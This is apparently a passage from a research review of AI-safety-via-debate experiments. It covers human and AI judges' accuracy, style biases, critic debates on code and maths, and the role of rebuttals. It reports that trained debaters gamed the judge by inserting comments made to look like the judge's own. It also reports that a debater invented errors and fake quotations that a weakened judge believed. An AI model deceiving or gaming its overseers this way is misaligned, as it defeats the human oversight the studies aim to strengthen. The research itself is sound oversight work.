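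The judge in this experiment also had to choose what to check. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters make that choice by narrowing the dispute to one small claim. One question about the step where the debaters disagree is much more useful than five about whatever the judge happens to notice. The experiment didn't test whether letting the debaters choose the question would have helped.

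The larger judge's success with no questions is also surprising, since it knew nothing about the continents. In the author's sample debate, the honest debater gives dates and percentages while the dishonest one mostly offers generalities, so the judge may have learned to trust detail. Detail would not help the judge in a dispute about a manager, because either debater can invent a detailed conversation with her.

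One of the questions, whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the state it targeted, does depend on a response, because that state learned to smelt iron. However, the description includes this response, so both debaters know about it and only the judge does not. A state deciding whether to impose a blockade would have no such record of how its rival would respond.

### Judges with nothing to check but the arguments

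People can sometimes judge claims more accurately after reading a debate, even if they can't check any of it. Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people's accuracy on contested factual claims rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate. Carro and colleagues tested claims about little-known developments in science and technology, and showed each participant only one debate so that earlier debates couldn't influence the verdict. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

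People were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy didn't help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Confident verdicts were more often correct. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the debate with others, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence. A judge who can decline to rule when unsure might therefore avoid many mistakes, although only about 28% of verdicts were that confident.

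Weaker AI judges had mixed results:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the other two changes were statistically significant. The comparison with people is less favourable to human judges than it first appears, because they had much more room to improve. The researchers had deliberately included many misinformed people, and even after the debate the human judges were less accurate than GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4. Some AI judges also improved when the researchers gave them false beliefs in about half of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, rose from 50.3% to 60.1%.

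All these claims are about facts the debaters could have learned in training, whereas a debater arguing about next week's negotiation has no such fact to recall.

Judges who can't check the debaters' claims may respond to how those claims are presented. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to decide who had committed the crime in a detective story they hadn't read. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story.

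In some debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's argument so that it was longer, was full of jargon, contained a logical fallacy, or kept returning to an early piece of information. On average, these changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The results were too uncertain to establish an effect for any one technique. The average effect may also be larger than in ordinary debates, because they kept only rewritten arguments that had swayed at least one AI judge.

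Style made a difference even though the crime had already happened and the story supplied evidence about it. Style could matter more in the employee's case, where the judge has less evidence to weigh against a confident description of the manager's mood. But many people have dealt with managers and may be harder to sway about them than about an unfamiliar crime. Liu and colleagues' results don't show which effect would be stronger.

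*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) comes closest to a behavioural prediction in one respect, because it considers questions whose true answer even the debaters don't have. It reports that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. This helps a judge only if the debaters' beliefs are accurate. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model that expects the manager to refuse, whoever has to argue that she'll agree will be at a disadvantage, even if she is about to say yes.

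### Solutions that the judge can test

In other experiments, the judge sees the whole problem and could in principle work out the answer, but often lacks the skill. This is more like Go, where the whole board is visible, than a sealed bid, where the amount is hidden. Elasky and colleagues tested such judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics.

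One model proposes a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons. They then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. This is a debate in the usual sense only when the critic disagrees. A reader of the 2026 post objected that the method was just a more elaborate way of grading answers, because nothing forced the two sides to oppose each other.

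The scores below are *macro-F1*, which averages how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones. A perfect judge scores 1. "Answer only" means the judge sees the proposed solution but no argument about it.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
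| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

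Elasky and colleagues report that judges did better with debate than with consultancy in five of the eight cases. Plain accuracy also rose in those five cases, by between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points, so the gains do not depend on scoring by macro-F1. The choice of comparison matters more. Compared with showing the judge the answer alone, debate brought a clear gain in four of the eight cases. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with a debate and 0.750 with the answer alone, so the debate only undid the harm caused by consultancy.

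The 2026 post describes this as a threshold of ability that the judge has to reach, though that ability is not just the number of problems the judge can solve. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone and gained a great deal from debate, whereas gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues identify two better predictors. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. In the programming debates, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 31% of the correct verdicts they reviewed, compared with 82% under consultancy.

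Even the judges that improved may not have been checking very well. Their scores came within three percentage points of the critic's, as they would if the judges mostly adopted the critic's opinion. The judges were also wrong much more often when the critic was wrong, although those problems were probably harder. If Bob overlooks the winning reply, such a judge will probably overlook it as well. This risk is greater because every critic came from the same family of models as its judge and might miss the same things.

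None of these tasks had an opponent, but a critic's search for an input that makes a program fail is much like a search for a counter-strategy. Debate helped most on the programming tasks, because judges stopped approving wrong solutions once someone had pointed to a specific fault. The experiments didn't include prover-estimator debate, so they can't show what happens when the critic knows there is a fault but can't find it.

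The debaters in these experiments were also not trained to win. Kenton and colleagues did train debaters in their 2026 work on mathematics, using a weaker judge who could try to solve each problem. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, often by adding comments written to look like the judge's. Its best accuracy was about 75% with a critic and 73% without one, and with a critic its accuracy held up much better as training continued. But the critics needed a word limit, because without one they wrote long objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was wrong.

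### When a rebuttal is needed

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, rebuttals made almost no difference. On the pairings in code and logic where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them between 94% and 99% of the time. This could be a problem for playing out a position, because each move rebuts the one before. If only the critic's opening matters, the debaters would have little reason to continue past White's first reply.

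But claims about a program and a Go move need different kinds of argument. "This program is correct" means that it gives the right output for every input, so a critic can refute it by naming one input on which it fails. The judge can then work through the program on that input, and no rebuttal can change the output. Similarly, once Bob names a door, the judge can calculate the loss under the guard's plan.

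Whether "Black wins with this move" is true depends on many further replies, so Bob's first reply settles very little. Suppose Bob has White answer by capturing one black stone, after which Black can capture five white ones. A novice who stops at White's reply will think Bob has refuted the move. Alice needs another turn to show that he hasn't, and Bob may need one after that. A chess judge would have the same problem with a sacrifice, in which a player gives up a piece to win something better later.

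Rebuttals can also help when one reply would settle the matter but the judge can't tell whether it works. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2026 by adding a turn in which Alice answers Bob. Their standard judge did no better with the extra turn. They then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. Bob began to invent errors in Alice's solution, and even quotations from it, and the judge often believed him. With Alice's rebuttal, the weakened judge supported nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did without it.

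The two sets of results are compatible, because a judge that can test an objection itself doesn't need to hear the answer to it. Without that ability, the judge has to rely on whoever spoke last. Some of the improvement may have come from Alice's tone, since she also learned to use capital letters and accuse Bob of lying. But the judge did return to the details of the mathematics, which suggests that the content of her answers also mattered.

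The lease dispute could need a rebuttal for the same reason. Bob says clauses 4 and 19 let the tenant out of the lease, and a judge who can't interpret contracts may believe him. Alice then points out that clause 20 requires the tenant to pay anyway. Without her rebuttal, Bob could win by naming any two clauses that sound bad together.

Playing out a game protects the judge better than a verbal debate does. In the mathematics debates, Bob could invent a quotation and a weak judge would believe it, but in Go he must make a legal move, and Alice can respond to it on the board. When Bob role-plays the manager, no rules limit what he can make her say. Alice can object that the real manager would never say it, but the judge cannot check.
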